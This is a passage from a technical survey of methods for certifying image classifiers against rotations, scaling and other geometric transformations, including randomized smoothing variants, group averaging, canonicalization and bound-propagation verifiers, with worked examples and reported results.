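Fischer and colleagues obtain a certificate by nesting one vote inside another. The outer vote randomizes the angle. For each angle, the inner vote adds pixel noise to the rotated image, so its label cannot change when the image changes by less than some ℓ2 distance E. The interpolation error is the difference between RᵦRᵧx and the single rotation of x by β + γ. If this error is always less than E, the inner vote gives both images the same label and the formula for r holds again. If the error bound fails for a small share ρ of the random angles β, p_A − ρ replaces p_A and p_B + ρ replaces p_B.

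The meaning of the certificate depends on which images E covers. A *distributional* guarantee uses images available before deployment. One version computes a separate E for each test image. This gives a certified accuracy, but does not let a running system certify the images it receives. For rotations of up to 30°, this version certified 90% of MNIST digits and 22% of CIFAR-10 images.

The other distributional version fixes one E for the whole data source, for example 0.55 on CIFAR-10, and estimates the share of images for which that E is large enough (at least 99%). A running system can then certify incoming images, with a small chance that E is too small for a particular one. Fischer and colleagues tried this on 100 MNIST digits that an attacker had already rotated by up to 30°. For 91 of them, they certified that the classifier gave the rotated digit the same label as the original, and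 that label was correct.

An *individual* guarantee concerns the received image. E must be valid for the original, which the system never sees, so the program works backwards from the received pixels to limit what the original could have been. Each received pixel is a weighted average of four original pixels whose brightness lies between 0 and 1. If a received pixel has brightness 0.9 and one original pixel had a weight of 0.6 in it, the other three contributed at most 0.4. That original pixel was therefore at least (0.9 − 0.4)/0.6 ≈ 0.83. Other received pixels narrow the range further, and E must cover every image within the resulting ranges. If the limits for some interval of angles contradict one another, the attacker cannot have used an angle in that interval.

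On MNIST digits rotated by up to 10°, the smoothed classifier labelled 82% of attacked images correctly, and the program certified that 81% received the same label as their originals. Each digit took about 25 seconds. For shifts of up to one pixel, the program certified only 59%. Fischer and colleagues report individual certificates only for MNIST and warn that the backward step can lose much precision.

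Their ImageNet results reach 16% at 30°, but these certificates hold only against an attacker who picks angles at random. Bounding the interpolation error over all the attacker's angles was too slow for large images, so the program used the largest error among ten random angles. The figures also differ from those in the conference version of the paper, because members of Li's team later found a bug in the code. Li and colleagues thank an outside researcher for finding a bug in their own first implementation. Anyone relying on such a certificate needs to know which version of the code produced it.

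The nested votes make certification slow. With 200 random angles and 15,000 noisy copies of each, certifying one CIFAR-10 image takes three million predictions, or about six minutes on the hardware Fischer and colleagues used. More computing can tighten the estimate of E, but it cannot remove the interpolation error itself, so the inner vote must always tolerate the difference between one rotation and two that add up to the same angle.

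### Resolvable and differentially resolvable transformations

Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), a framework by Li and colleagues, sorts transformations by whether applying one twice is equivalent to applying it once with a different parameter. A transformation φ is *resolvable* if applying it with parameter α and then with β gives the same image as applying it once with a parameter computed from α and β. For each α, this combined parameter must vary smoothly with β and be different for different values of β. If the combined parameter is simply α + β, the transformation is *additive*.

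| Transformation | Class | Combined parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | resolvable, additive | squared blur radii add |
| Brightness | resolvable, additive | brightness changes add |
| Whole-pixel shift, mirror padding | resolvable, additive | shifts add |
| Brightness with contrast | resolvable, not additive | depends on the order |
| Blur, shift, brightness and contrast together | resolvable, not additive | depends on the order |
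| Rotation | differentially resolvable | none |
| Scaling | differentially resolvable | none |

Changing brightness and contrast together is a resolvable transformation, but not an additive one. It adds b to every pixel and then multiplies by a positive factor. Suppose the first change doubles the contrast and the second raises the brightness by 0.2. A single transformation that raises the brightness by 0.1 and then doubles the contrast gives the same image. Its parameters can be calculated from those of the two changes, but its b is 0.1 rather than their sum, 0.2.

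The best random distribution depends on the transformation. Blur can only increase, so Li and colleagues draw its parameter from an exponential distribution, which has no negative values. For exponential noise with mean m, their general condition gives a radius of m · ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))). At p_A = 0.99 this is 3.91m, compared with 2.33m for Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation. In their experiments, exponential noise also gave larger certified radii on average than uniform noise or a Gaussian folded onto the positive numbers.

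Rotation and scaling are not resolvable because of interpolation. Li and colleagues call them *differentially resolvable*, meaning that a resolvable transformation leads from any rotated version of the image to any other. That transformation is the addition of pixel values, since

R_α x = R_β x + δ, with δ = R_α x − R_β x.

This holds trivially for any two images. It is useful because δ is small when the angles are close, and ordinary smoothing with pixel noise already certifies classifiers against small additive changes.

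### The TSS procedure for rotation

For rotations, TSS randomizes only the pixels and uses rotated images as checkpoints along the range of angles. It certifies all angles from a to b in four steps.

1. Spread N angles α₁, …, α_N evenly over the range, including both ends, and rotate the original image by each of them.
2. Add Gaussian pixel noise to each rotated image many times and let the base classifier vote. All N votes must choose the same class. Compute the certified ℓ2 radius for each image from its p_A and p_B, using the formula above with σ as the pixel noise, and call the smallest one R.
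3. Compute an upper bound M on the ℓ2 distance between any rotated image in the range and the nearest of the N checkpoints.
4. Certify the whole range if M is less than R.

The certificate holds because the image rotated by any angle between a and b lies within M of some checkpoint, and the vote gives the same answer everywhere within R of that checkpoint. Since M is less than R, the answer at the new angle matches the answer at the checkpoints. The main advantage over the nested votes of Fischer and colleagues, where the error E remains, is that no image is rotated twice and M can be made as small as necessary by using more checkpoints.

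Li and colleagues also call M a bound on the interpolation error, but M compares two single rotations, so it measures something different from E.

The hard part is step 3, since M must hold for all angles. TSS places n finer angles between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and computes the distances there. Let Dᵢ(α) be the squared ℓ2 distance between R_α x and the i-th checkpoint, let h be the spacing of the finer angles in radians, and let L be a limit on how fast any Dᵢ can change per radian (a Lipschitz constant). Between two neighbouring fine angles c and d, the squared distance to the nearest checkpoint is at most

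½ · min{Dᵢ(c) + Dᵢ(d), Dᵢ₊₁(c) + Dᵢ₊₁(d)} + L · h,

because Dᵢ cannot rise above the average of its two end values by more than L · h. M is the square root of the largest such value over the whole range.

Li and colleagues calculate L from the pixels inside the largest centred circle. For each pixel, they multiply twice its distance from the centre by both the greatest brightness and the greatest brightness difference in the grid cells that its source point passes through. They add up these products over all pixels and colour channels for each interval between checkpoints, and L is the largest of these sums. Pixels far from the centre count more because their source points move faster. The black mask outside the circle keeps L finite.

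The two levels save a great deal of computation. With N = 556 checkpoints and n = 200 finer angles in each gap, the program rotates the image about 111,000 times but runs the vote only 556 times. Computing M for a CIFAR-10 image took under two seconds with ten parallel processes. The program computes M first because M depends only on the image and can be reused for any network. During the vote, it stops sampling at a checkpoint once the lower bound on the radius exceeds M, and it stops processing the image at the first checkpoint that fails.

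If each of 556 votes had an independent 0.1% chance of a false bound, the chance of at least one false bound would be about 43%. The certificate must therefore divide its total permitted error among the checkpoints and among repeated looks at the same vote. Fischer and colleagues divide theirs among their random angles in the same way. The stricter limit on each vote reduces the radius only slightly. When all 10,000 samples in a vote agree, tightening the permitted error from 0.1% to 0.1%/556 lowers the largest possible radius from about 3.2σ to 3.0σ.

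### A worked case, and what to change when the check fails

Let σ = 0.25, and suppose that at the checkpoint with the closest vote the bounds are p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. The smallest radius is then

R = 0.125 · (1.2816 + 1.2816) ≈ 0.32.

For the 5 × 5 white-line image and the range from −30° to 30°, the mask leaves only the nine central pixels. If two rotation angles are on the same side of 0°, both within 45° of it, and differ by Δ, the rotated images are exactly 2√3 · sin(Δ/2) apart.

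With three checkpoints, at −30°, 0° and 30°, the check fails because the worst angles, −15° and 15°, are at a distance of 0.45 from the nearest checkpoint. With four, at −30°, −10°, 10° and 30°, no angle is more than 10° from a checkpoint and the true distance is at most 0.302. That is small enough to pass, but the program has only an upper bound on the distance. The formula for L gives 11.7 per radian, and with n = 200 the bound is M = 0.334, which is too large. With n = 1,000 the bound drops to 0.309 and the range is certified.

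A photograph has far more pixels and edges than this image, so the distance grows much faster with the angle and N is in the hundreds. The remedies are the same, and it makes sense to start with those that need the least computation.

- Raise n if the term L · h makes up much of the bound. This only requires more image rotations.
- Raise N if the distances themselves are too large. Doubling the number of checkpoints roughly halves them, but it doubles the number of votes.
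- Use more noisy copies per vote if p_A is only slightly too low. A larger sample tightens the confidence bound, though it cannot lift p_A above the true probability.
- Raise σ and retrain the network with the new noise level. At the same probabilities, σ = 0.5 would double R to 0.64, but the probabilities usually fall because the images are noisier.
- Certify a narrower range if the vote at some checkpoint picks a different class. No choice of N or n can help there, because the smoothed classifier really does change its answer.

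The noise level has a large effect on photographs. Li and colleagues measured these accuracies (%) on ImageNet for rotations within ±30°.

| Pixel noise σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8 | 55.6 |
| 0.50 | 30.4 | 46.2 |
| 1.00 | 20.0 | 32.2 |

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly when the base network is not robust to Gaussian noise, and that training on noisy images helps. Li and colleagues train this way and also penalize inconsistent predictions on different noisy copies of an image.

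### What TSS certified, and what the certificate buys

Li and colleagues tested 500 images from each dataset. The table gives the certified accuracy (%) of TSS. It also gives the accuracy (%) of TSS and an ordinary network of the same architecture under adaptive attacks, which search for the most harmful parameter.

| Data | Transformation | TSS, certified | TSS, attacked | Ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
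| MNIST | rotation ±50° | 97.4 | 98.2 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±10° | 70.6 | 76.4 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±30° | 63.6 | 69.4 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | rotation ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | scaling ±30% | 58.8 | 67.0 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet | scaling ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

For rotations of up to ±30° on CIFAR-10, TSS's certified accuracy is 42 points higher than the ordinary network's accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, the two networks are about equally accurate under rotation attacks, with a gap of 0.8 points, or four images out of 500. On unaltered images, the ordinary network gets 74.4% right and the smoothed one 46.2%. The ordinary network is also more accurate under scaling attacks. Li and colleagues explain that a single rotation or scaling is a weak attack on ImageNet, while the pixel noise lowers TSS's accuracy with or without an attack.

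On ImageNet, the certificates give a lower bound on accuracy under rotation. For 152 of the 500 test images (30.4%), no rotation within ±30° changes the correct answer, apart from a small statistical chance of error. The ordinary network's 37.0% is an upper bound, which a better attack could lower. The lower bound is useful to someone who must document a worst case, and the certificates also identify which test images are safe. With only 500 images, the 30.4% is uncertain by about four percentage points either way.

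TSS is a poor choice against this threat if no proof is needed. The ImageNet network that Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten transformations has no certificate, but it kept 52.76% accuracy on a harder test that also included shifts, well above the 37.8% of TSS. TSS becomes a better choice when the attacker may also change brightness and add pixel noise.

The certificates are also distributional in the sense of Fischer and colleagues, so if an input image is already tilted, TSS certifies only further rotations of that tilted image.

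### Transformations without a formula

Zoom blur, defocus and pixelation are harder to handle than rotation, because TSS needs a separately derived bound for each transformation and these have no convenient formula. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a second neural network to imitate the transformation. This surrogate encodes the image and the parameter θ separately, adds the two codes, and turns the sum back into an image:

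τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

The smoothed classifier then adds noise in two places, with standard deviation σ₁ on the parameter and σ₂ on the summed code. When F₁ is linear, with matrix A, the certified radius is

r = (1/(2K)) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where K is the largest value of √(1/σ₁² + ‖J − A‖²/σ₂²) over the permitted parameters. J is the rate at which the code of the transformed image changes with the parameter. If the code moves exactly as A predicts, J − A is zero and the radius is the same as for an additive transformation. Otherwise ‖J − A‖ measures how far the transformation is from being additive, and the extra noise σ₂ pays for the difference.

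On CIFAR-10, Hao and colleagues used GSmooth to certify 44.6% of images against zoom blur, 39.7% against rotational blur, 25.0% against defocus and 45.3% against pixelation. None of the earlier methods they compared could certify any images against these changes. For rotations within ±10°, GSmooth certified 65.6%, five percentage points less than TSS. Hao and colleagues suggest that this is because TSS uses a tighter Lipschitz bound, derived specifically for rotation.

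The surrogate only approximates the real transformation, and Hao and colleagues prove that this shrinks the certified radius by at most a factor of 1 − Cε, where ε limits the approximation error and C depends on the surrogate. Both ε and K are maxima over a continuous set of parameters. A search that misses either maximum would make the radius too large, so a strict proof needs upper bounds on both, not just measurements.

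### Combinations of resolvable transformations

In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023) certify classifiers against sequences of resolvable transformations, such as a contrast change followed by a shift. They bound how fast the smoothed classifier's probability for the correct class can fall as the transformation parameters change. They then add up this bound along a path from the unaltered image to a chosen set of parameters to check whether the probability could drop to one half on the way. If it cannot, this one check certifies every point on the path, so the certified region can be irregular rather than a ball.

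On ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues certified 66% of images against gamma correction, which raises every brightness to a power, and 46% against a brightness change of up to 0.2 combined with shifts of up to 56 pixels along each axis. When they ran TSS, the method of Li and colleagues, against the same combination, it certified 2%. For shifts alone, they report 49% for their own method and 28% for TSS. The 28% seems to understate what TSS can do, because a shift of 56 pixels along both axes has a length of 79 pixels, and Li and colleagues had already certified 50.0% against all shifts of up to 100 pixels. Korzh and colleagues used 1,000 random copies per image and Li and colleagues used 100,000, which may explain part of the difference.

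General Lipschitz does not cover rotation, because rotation is not resolvable. Korzh and colleagues name differentially resolvable transformations as future work. For most combinations of transformations, they estimate their bounds numerically from samples, so the certificate has a numerical error as well as the usual statistical one. They certified only 9% for wide contrast changes combined with shifts, because the vote for the correct class often fell below one half.

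### Work from 2025 and 2026

TSS could reuse some recent improvements to randomized smoothing. Once M is known, the rotation check depends on the network only through R, the ordinary radius for pixel noise, so any valid method that certifies a larger radius also certifies more rotations. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new radius from the smoothness of the classifier near the image and also gives tighter confidence intervals for the class probabilities. The paper is about pixel noise, and a natural next step would be to try its radius in the TSS check.

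The number of samples needed is still a problem. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) mentions a search procedure that uses fewer noisy copies per input while limiting how much the radius may shrink. The reduction could be larger in TSS, which repeats the vote at every checkpoint.

*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) classifies radar images by voting over synthesized views of the object instead of copies with random noise. At an equal number of predictions, this resisted attacks better than voting over noisy copies, and it also improved accuracy on unaltered images. These results are accuracies under particular attacks. Certifying a range of viewpoints would require a proven limit, analogous to M, on how far any real view can lie from the synthesized ones.

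## Smoothing over the whole symmetry group

Gaussian smoothing of the angle certifies only a limited range of rotations, because an attacker's rotation shifts the centre of the Gaussian and so changes the class probabilities. If the classifier draws its angles uniformly from the full circle, a rotation leaves their distribution unchanged. The vote is then exactly invariant for any base classifier, as long as the transformations compose exactly.

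### Why the probabilities stay the same

Let G be a group for which applying h and then g to an input gives exactly the same result as applying the single member gh. Draw g uniformly from G, and let p_c(x) be the probability that the base classifier f gives gx the label c. If an attacker replaces x with hx, the vote runs on random copies ghx instead, so

p_c(hx) = P[f(ghx) = c] = P[f(g′x) = c] = p_c(x), with g′ = gh.

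This change of variable works because gh is also uniformly distributed. Multiplying every member of the group by h only reorders the group.

For example, suppose f labels a scanned mug correctly when it is turned about its vertical axis by any angle from 0° to 216°, which is 60% of the circle. If an attacker first turns the mug by 100°, the random angles that give the right answer run from 260° through 0° to 116°. That arc is also 216° long, so "mug" still gets 60% of the vote.

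Since class probabilities are the same for every member of x's orbit, any positive margin between the top two classes on x certifies the whole orbit. With a top-class share of 0.52 and σ = 20°, Gaussian smoothing would certify about 1° in either direction, whereas the uniform vote certifies all 360°. But a class's share depends on which rotations are sampled. For a classifier trained on upright objects, it may be 0.99 over small tilts and 0.2 over the full circle.

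The proof requires a uniform distribution on the group. Every compact group has exactly one probability distribution that multiplication by a group member leaves unchanged, called the normalized Haar measure. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) uses this standard fact. Finite groups and rotations are compact, which roughly means that their parameters stay bounded. On a finite group, the distribution gives each member the same probability, and for rotations about one axis it makes every angle equally likely. For rotations in three dimensions, a program can draw four independent Gaussian numbers and scale them to length 1 to get a quaternion, which encodes a rotation. Drawing three Euler angles uniformly would favour some orientations, and the proof would no longer hold.

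### Finite groups

For a finite group, a program can apply every member to the input and count the votes exactly. Suppose the labels for the four quarter turns of an image are "truck", "truck", "car" and "truck". Turning the image changes the order of these labels, but "truck" still wins by three to one. The program must break ties by a fixed order of the classes, because choosing the label from the 0° copy would make the result depend on the image's orientation.

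The program can also average the network's class scores, which is called group averaging. Dym and colleagues note that the averaged scores are continuous if the network's scores are, and that averaging does not change a function that is already invariant.

Like a G-CNN, either version certifies the orbit of any input deterministically, but it must run the network once per group member. Four quarter turns take four runs, about the same factor that Zaheer and colleagues counted for building four orientations into a network. The 24 rotations of a cube take 24 runs, and all wrap-around shifts of a 32 × 32 image take 1,024, or 4,096 when combined with quarter turns.

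### How many samples a continuous group needs

A program cannot try every angle, so it estimates the vote from n random ones. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the estimate can stray. The chance that the observed share p̂ exceeds the true share by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). To show with confidence 1 − α that the true share is above one half, the program therefore needs

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2(p̂ − ½)²).

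With α = 0.001 and p̂ = 0.52, this is 6.908/0.0008, or 8,635 samples. The requirement falls quickly as the share rises.

| Observed top-class share | Samples needed at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 34,539 |
| 0.52 | 8,635 |
| 0.60 | 346 |
| 0.75 | 56 |
| 0.90 | 22 |

Hoeffding's inequality requires somewhat more samples than necessary. The exact binomial bound that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter use for pixel noise needs about 6,000 samples at a share of 0.52. With either bound, the program chooses the candidate class from a separate sample, as before, and must fix n in advance, because drawing more samples until the test passes would invalidate the stated confidence.

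The table uses the observed share. If the true share is 0.52, the observed share falls below 0.52 in about half of all runs, and 8,635 samples are then too few. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees passing the test in at least 99.9% of runs with 34,539 samples, four times as many.

With more than two classes, the top class may win with less than half the vote. Suppose there are ten classes, and the top class has an observed share of 0.40 and the runner-up 0.30. The program can compare the top class with each of the other nine and divide the permitted error among these comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the differences in vote share, shows that 1,821 samples are enough.

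### Abstention, and what sampling does to invariance

As with pixel noise, the program abstains if the lower bound on the top class's share does not exceed one half. It could instead choose a label from a bare majority of the samples, but the true majority might be different. Abstentions count as failures in certified accuracy.

The ideal vote, computed from the true probabilities, is exactly invariant. The program estimates this vote from new samples on each run, so it may label an object but abstain on a rotated copy, especially if the true share is close to one half. Two runs can return different labels only if at least one of them relied on a false bound, and the probability of that is at most 0.2% when α = 0.001.

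Reusing the same random angles every time makes the program repeatable but does not restore invariance. If the angles are 13°, 140° and 275° and an attacker turns the object by 5°, the program tests it at 18°, 145° and 280° instead, where the answers may differ. A fixed list works only if it forms a group, such as all multiples of 10°, and then the exact guarantee covers only those rotations.

### Where uniform smoothing fails

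No uniform distribution exists over all shifts of the plane or all scales. A uniform distribution would give the same probability to every interval of equal length along a line of shifts. The line divides into infinitely many such intervals, so their total probability would be zero or infinite, not 1. Scales have the same problem, because the factors from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and so on would all need equal probability.

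Drawing shifts uniformly from a finite range gives a weaker result. Let a program shift a point cloud along one axis by a random distance between −L and L. An attacker's shift of size s moves this interval, which changes any class probability by at most s/(2L). The vote is safe as long as

s < 2L(p − ½),

where p is the top-class share. With L = 5 metres and p = 0.9, the certificate covers shifts of less than 4 metres. For point clouds there is a simpler solution, which is to subtract the average position of the points before classification. This cancels any shift exactly.

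Interpolation breaks the proof for images, as it does for Gaussian smoothing of the angle. The ideal vote over all angles is still exactly invariant to quarter turns if the image is square, the rotation is about its exact centre and the padding turns with the image. For other angles, the program would need something like the inner vote over pixel noise that Fischer and colleagues use to account for the interpolation error.

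Invariance is also of little use if the classifier is wrong over most of the orbit. In *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023), a standard 50-layer network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with only small rotations classified 96.97% of upright images correctly, but its average accuracy over eight orientations 45° apart was 57.77%. That average guarantees a correct majority on only 15.5% of the images, though the actual share could be much higher, depending on how the errors are spread. Training on all rotations raised the average to 90.11%, which guarantees a correct majority on at least 80.2%, but lowered accuracy on upright images to 94.91%.

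The problem is worse for very large groups. Dym and colleagues converted MNIST digits into lists of 100 points and trained a network to ignore their order. Averaging over 25 random orderings gave 22.6% accuracy, compared with 25.5% for a network with no invariance. A list of 100 points has so many orderings that the network could not learn to classify most of them.

Finally, as with a G-CNN, the label must not depend on the transformation. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) say that ignoring rotation may be desirable when outlining cell nuclei.

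### Averaging over a few poses

A program can get the same invariance from far fewer copies if it chooses them according to the input. Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021), in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, call the chosen set of transformations a frame, F(x), and require it to transform with the input, so that F(hx) = hF(x). They average f(g⁻¹x) over all g in F(x). If an attacker replaces x with hx, each g in the frame becomes hg, and since (hg)⁻¹hx = g⁻¹x, the network receives the same copies as before.

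For point clouds, Puny and colleagues centre the points, compute the directions in which they spread out most and least, and rotate the cloud to line these directions up with the coordinate axes. Each direction can point either way, which leaves eight poses in three dimensions, or four without mirror images. Running the network on these four poses replaces thousands of random samples, and the invariance is exact wherever the directions are uniquely defined.

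Frame averaging also preserved accuracy well in their tests. In one test, networks estimated the direction perpendicular to an object's surface at each point. When the test objects were randomly rotated, the error of DGCNN, an ordinary point-cloud network, rose from 0.070 to 0.193. With frame averaging, the error was 0.067 on the original objects and 0.069 on the rotated ones. The Vector Neuron version of the same network, which has rotation built into its layers, had errors of 0.133 and 0.130.

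A second test compared running times for predicting the positions of five charged particles. The other three networks in the table also have the symmetry built into their layers.

| Network | Mean squared error | Time per run (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| SE(3)-Transformer | 0.0244 | 0.1346 |
| Tensor Field Network | 0.0155 | 0.0343 |
| EGNN | 0.0071 | 0.0062 |
| Ordinary graph network with frame averaging | 0.0057 | 0.0041 |

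The drawback is that the frame can jump. For example, an equilateral triangle spreads equally in every direction. Stretching it very slightly upwards makes its main direction vertical, while stretching it very slightly sideways makes its main direction horizontal. The program therefore turns these two almost identical triangles to poses 90° apart, and the network may label them differently.

### Canonicalization

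Canonicalization reduces the frame to a single pose. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) defines a canonical map as a function that sends every member of an orbit to the same member. A classifier applied only to this canonical member is invariant by construction and needs one run per input. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats frame averaging as a form of canonicalization and uses this view to design better frames.

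Mondal and colleagues train a small G-CNN to choose the pose. It scores each orientation, and the program undoes the highest-scoring rotation before passing the image to a pretrained classifier. Training on the classification loss alone left CIFAR-10 images in inconsistent orientations, so they added a penalty for turning training images away from their original pose. The table shows the 50-layer network's accuracy (%) on upright images and its average accuracy over the eight orientations.

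| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, upright | CIFAR-10, eight | CIFAR-100, upright | CIFAR-100, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rotations | 96.97 | 57.77 | 85.84 | 44.86 |
| All rotations | 94.91 | 90.11 | 80.21 | 74.12 |
| The eight rotations | 95.76 | 94.36 | 83.00 | 79.72 |
| Canonicalization | 93.29 | 92.96 | 78.50 | 77.52 |
| Canonicalization with penalty | 96.19 | 95.31 | 83.44 | 82.09 |

With the penalty, canonicalization gave the best average over the eight orientations with little loss of upright accuracy. The remaining gap of 0.88 points on CIFAR-10 shows that the invariance is not exact, which Mondal and colleagues attribute to rotation artifacts. Quarter turns avoid these artifacts. When they added a quarter-turn canonicalizer to Segment Anything, a large network that outlines objects, its score was 62.13 both on the original images and averaged over the four orientations. Without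 the canonicalizer, the scores were 62.34 and 58.78. The canonicalizer increased the number of weights by 0.3% and the running time by 7.3%, whereas averaging the network's outputs over four orientations would have roughly quadrupled the running time.

Canonicalization also works for groups that have no uniform distribution. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) uses it for changes of scale. The network that chooses the pose does not have to be equivariant either. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) passes every transformed copy of the image through an ordinary network, then chooses a pose by comparing the outputs with a reference vector.

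If an image looks the same after a half turn, no rule can determine which of its two orientations is the right one. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) describes the usual solution, a weaker condition called relaxed equivariance that permits either choice. The choice doesn't affect a classifier, because both orientations produce the same image. A tie between poses that look different is more serious, because a rule such as "take the first" could give different results for an image and its rotated copy.

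Jumps are harder to avoid. Suppose a program rotates a point cloud in the plane until its first point lies on the positive horizontal axis. If the first point is at (0.01, 0) and the second at (1, 0), nothing moves. If noise shifts the first point to (−0.01, 0), the program rotates the cloud by 180° and the second point lands at (−1, 0), so a change of 0.02 in one point moves another by 2.

Dym and colleagues prove that every canonicalization for rotations has such jumps if the points are numbered and there are at least as many points as dimensions. In the plane, no frame of limited size with equal weights avoids them either. Whether a continuous canonicalization exists for unnumbered points is an open question.

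A certificate for rotation alone remains valid despite the jumps, since the canonical pose is the same over the whole orbit. But if an attacker can also add noise, a tiny change may give the network a completely different pose, so a noise certificate for the network at one pose does not cover the whole system.

Dym and colleagues remove the jumps by averaging over several poses with unequal weights. In the plane, they align each point in turn with the horizontal axis and give a pose zero weight when its point is too close to the centre. This takes up to one network run per point. In three dimensions, the number of runs for n points can reach n(n − 1), or 1,047,552 for a cloud of 1,024 points, far more than most sampled votes require. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) instead lets the task network determine the pose, and reports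 that this preserves continuity.

### Learning which poses to sample

Uniform sampling runs the network as often on poses it handles badly as on those it handles well. *Learning Probabilistic Symmetrization for Architecture Agnostic Equivariance* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the uniform distribution with a learned one that depends on the input. A small equivariant network takes the input and random noise and outputs a transformation g, and the main network then processes g⁻¹x. For every h in the group, g must be as likely for x as hg is for hx. The main network then receives the same distribution of copies for x and hx, which again leaves every class probability unchanged.

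On the particle task, Kim and colleagues applied four methods to the same type of graph network. The frame-averaging and canonicalization errors come from earlier papers.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Frame averaging | 0.0057 |
| Canonicalization | 0.0043 |
| Uniform averaging over rotations and reflections | 0.00408 |
| Learned distribution | 0.00386 |

Uniform averaging, the simplest of the four, came close to the learned distribution. However, on a task that required sorting graphs of up to 64 nodes into two classes regardless of how the nodes were numbered, uniform averaging and canonicalization both scored 50%, no better than guessing, while frame averaging and the learned distribution scored 100%. When Kim and colleagues used a pretrained vision transformer to find patterns in larger graphs, frame averaging scored lowest at 80.0%, followed by uniform averaging at 84.6%,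 canonicalization at 86.5% and the learned distribution at 86.7%. Frame averaging did badly because the transformer memorized the poses of the training graphs.

A learned distribution still requires one run of the main network per sample, and its certificate still holds only with a stated confidence, but it could need far fewer samples. If learning raised the top-class share from 0.52 to 0.90, the number would fall from 8,635 to 22. Kim and colleagues found that the main network's outputs varied less between samples than under uniform averaging. However, the certificate depends on the small network being exactly equivariant, whereas uniform smoothing puts no conditions on any network.

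## Certifying a range of angles by bound propagation

Unlike randomized smoothing, bound propagation certifies a single run of the network, and its certificates are deterministic.

A geometric verifier first computes an enclosure, a set of images defined by simple inequalities that contains every rotated version of the input image between two given angles. It then bounds the network's class scores over the whole enclosure. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the enclosure, no rotation in the range changes the prediction.

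The enclosure also contains images that no rotation produces. A certificate for the whole enclosure still holds for every rotated image in it. But the verifier may fail to certify a safe image, either because the network misclassifies one of the extra images or because the bounds on the network's scores are too loose.

### Bounds on the network's scores

The two-neuron network from the first section shows how much the second stage matters. It outputs "seven" if h₂ − h₁ is positive, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). For x₁ in [0.4, 0.8] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.5], interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −0.2 on h₂ − h₁, although the true minimum is 0.2.

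Verifiers such as DeepPoly and CROWN use linear bounds instead of constant ones. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.7, and on that range the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two end values. This gives

h₁ ≤ 0.875 · (x₁ − x₂) + 0.0875.

Since x₁ + x₂ is always positive, h₂ equals x₁ + x₂. Subtracting gives

h₂ − h₁ ≥ 0.125 · x₁ + 1.875 · x₂ − 0.0875,

which is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals 0.15. The linear bounds certify the answer because they keep track of how both neurons depend on the same inputs.

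A complete verifier, such as VENUS, treats each ReLU as a choice between its two linear pieces. It gives an exact answer for the enclosure, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, which limits the method to fairly small networks.

### Intervals and lines for each pixel

The simplest enclosure gives each pixel a lowest and a highest brightness. In the white-line image, for angles θ from 0° to 30°, the pixel at (0, 2) has brightness 2 sin θ and the pixel at (1, 1) has brightness 2 − cos θ − sin θ. As in the earlier example, this enclosure includes an image that no angle in the range produces, with 0 at (0, 2) and 0.634 at (1, 1).

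Bounds that are linear in the angle θ rule this image out. They confine each pixel's value to a narrow band between two lines, and θ is the same for every pixel. If the pixel at (0, 2) is black, its lower line implies that θ is almost 0°. At that angle, the lower line for the pixel at (1, 1) is about 0.96, so that pixel cannot be 0.634.

### DeepG on one pixel

DeepG, a system by Balunović and colleagues, computes such lines for every pixel in three steps. The example below applies these steps to the pixel at (0, 2) for angles from 0° to 30°, with θ in degrees.

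1. *Fit lines to sampled angles.* At 0°, 10°, 20° and 30° the brightness is 0, 0.347, 0.684 and 1. Among all lines that stay on or below these four points, DeepG chooses the one with the smallest average gap, which is θ/30. The best line from above is 0.0106 + 0.03367θ, which passes through the points at 10° and 20°. It is not yet sound, meaning that it does not hold at every angle. At 15° the pixel has brightness 0.518 and the line only reaches 0.516.
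2. *Bound the slope of the error.* The error is the brightness minus the line. The brightness rises by between 0.03023 and 0.03491 per degree and the line by 0.03367, so the error changes by at most 0.00344 per degree.
3. *Shift the lines until they are sound.* Cut the range into 30 pieces of 1° and compute the error at the midpoint of each. The largest value is 0.0020. No angle is more than half a degree from a midpoint, so the error can exceed this by at most 0.5 × 0.00344 = 0.0017. Raising the line by 0.0037 therefore makes it sound. The same calculation lowers the other line by 0.0008.

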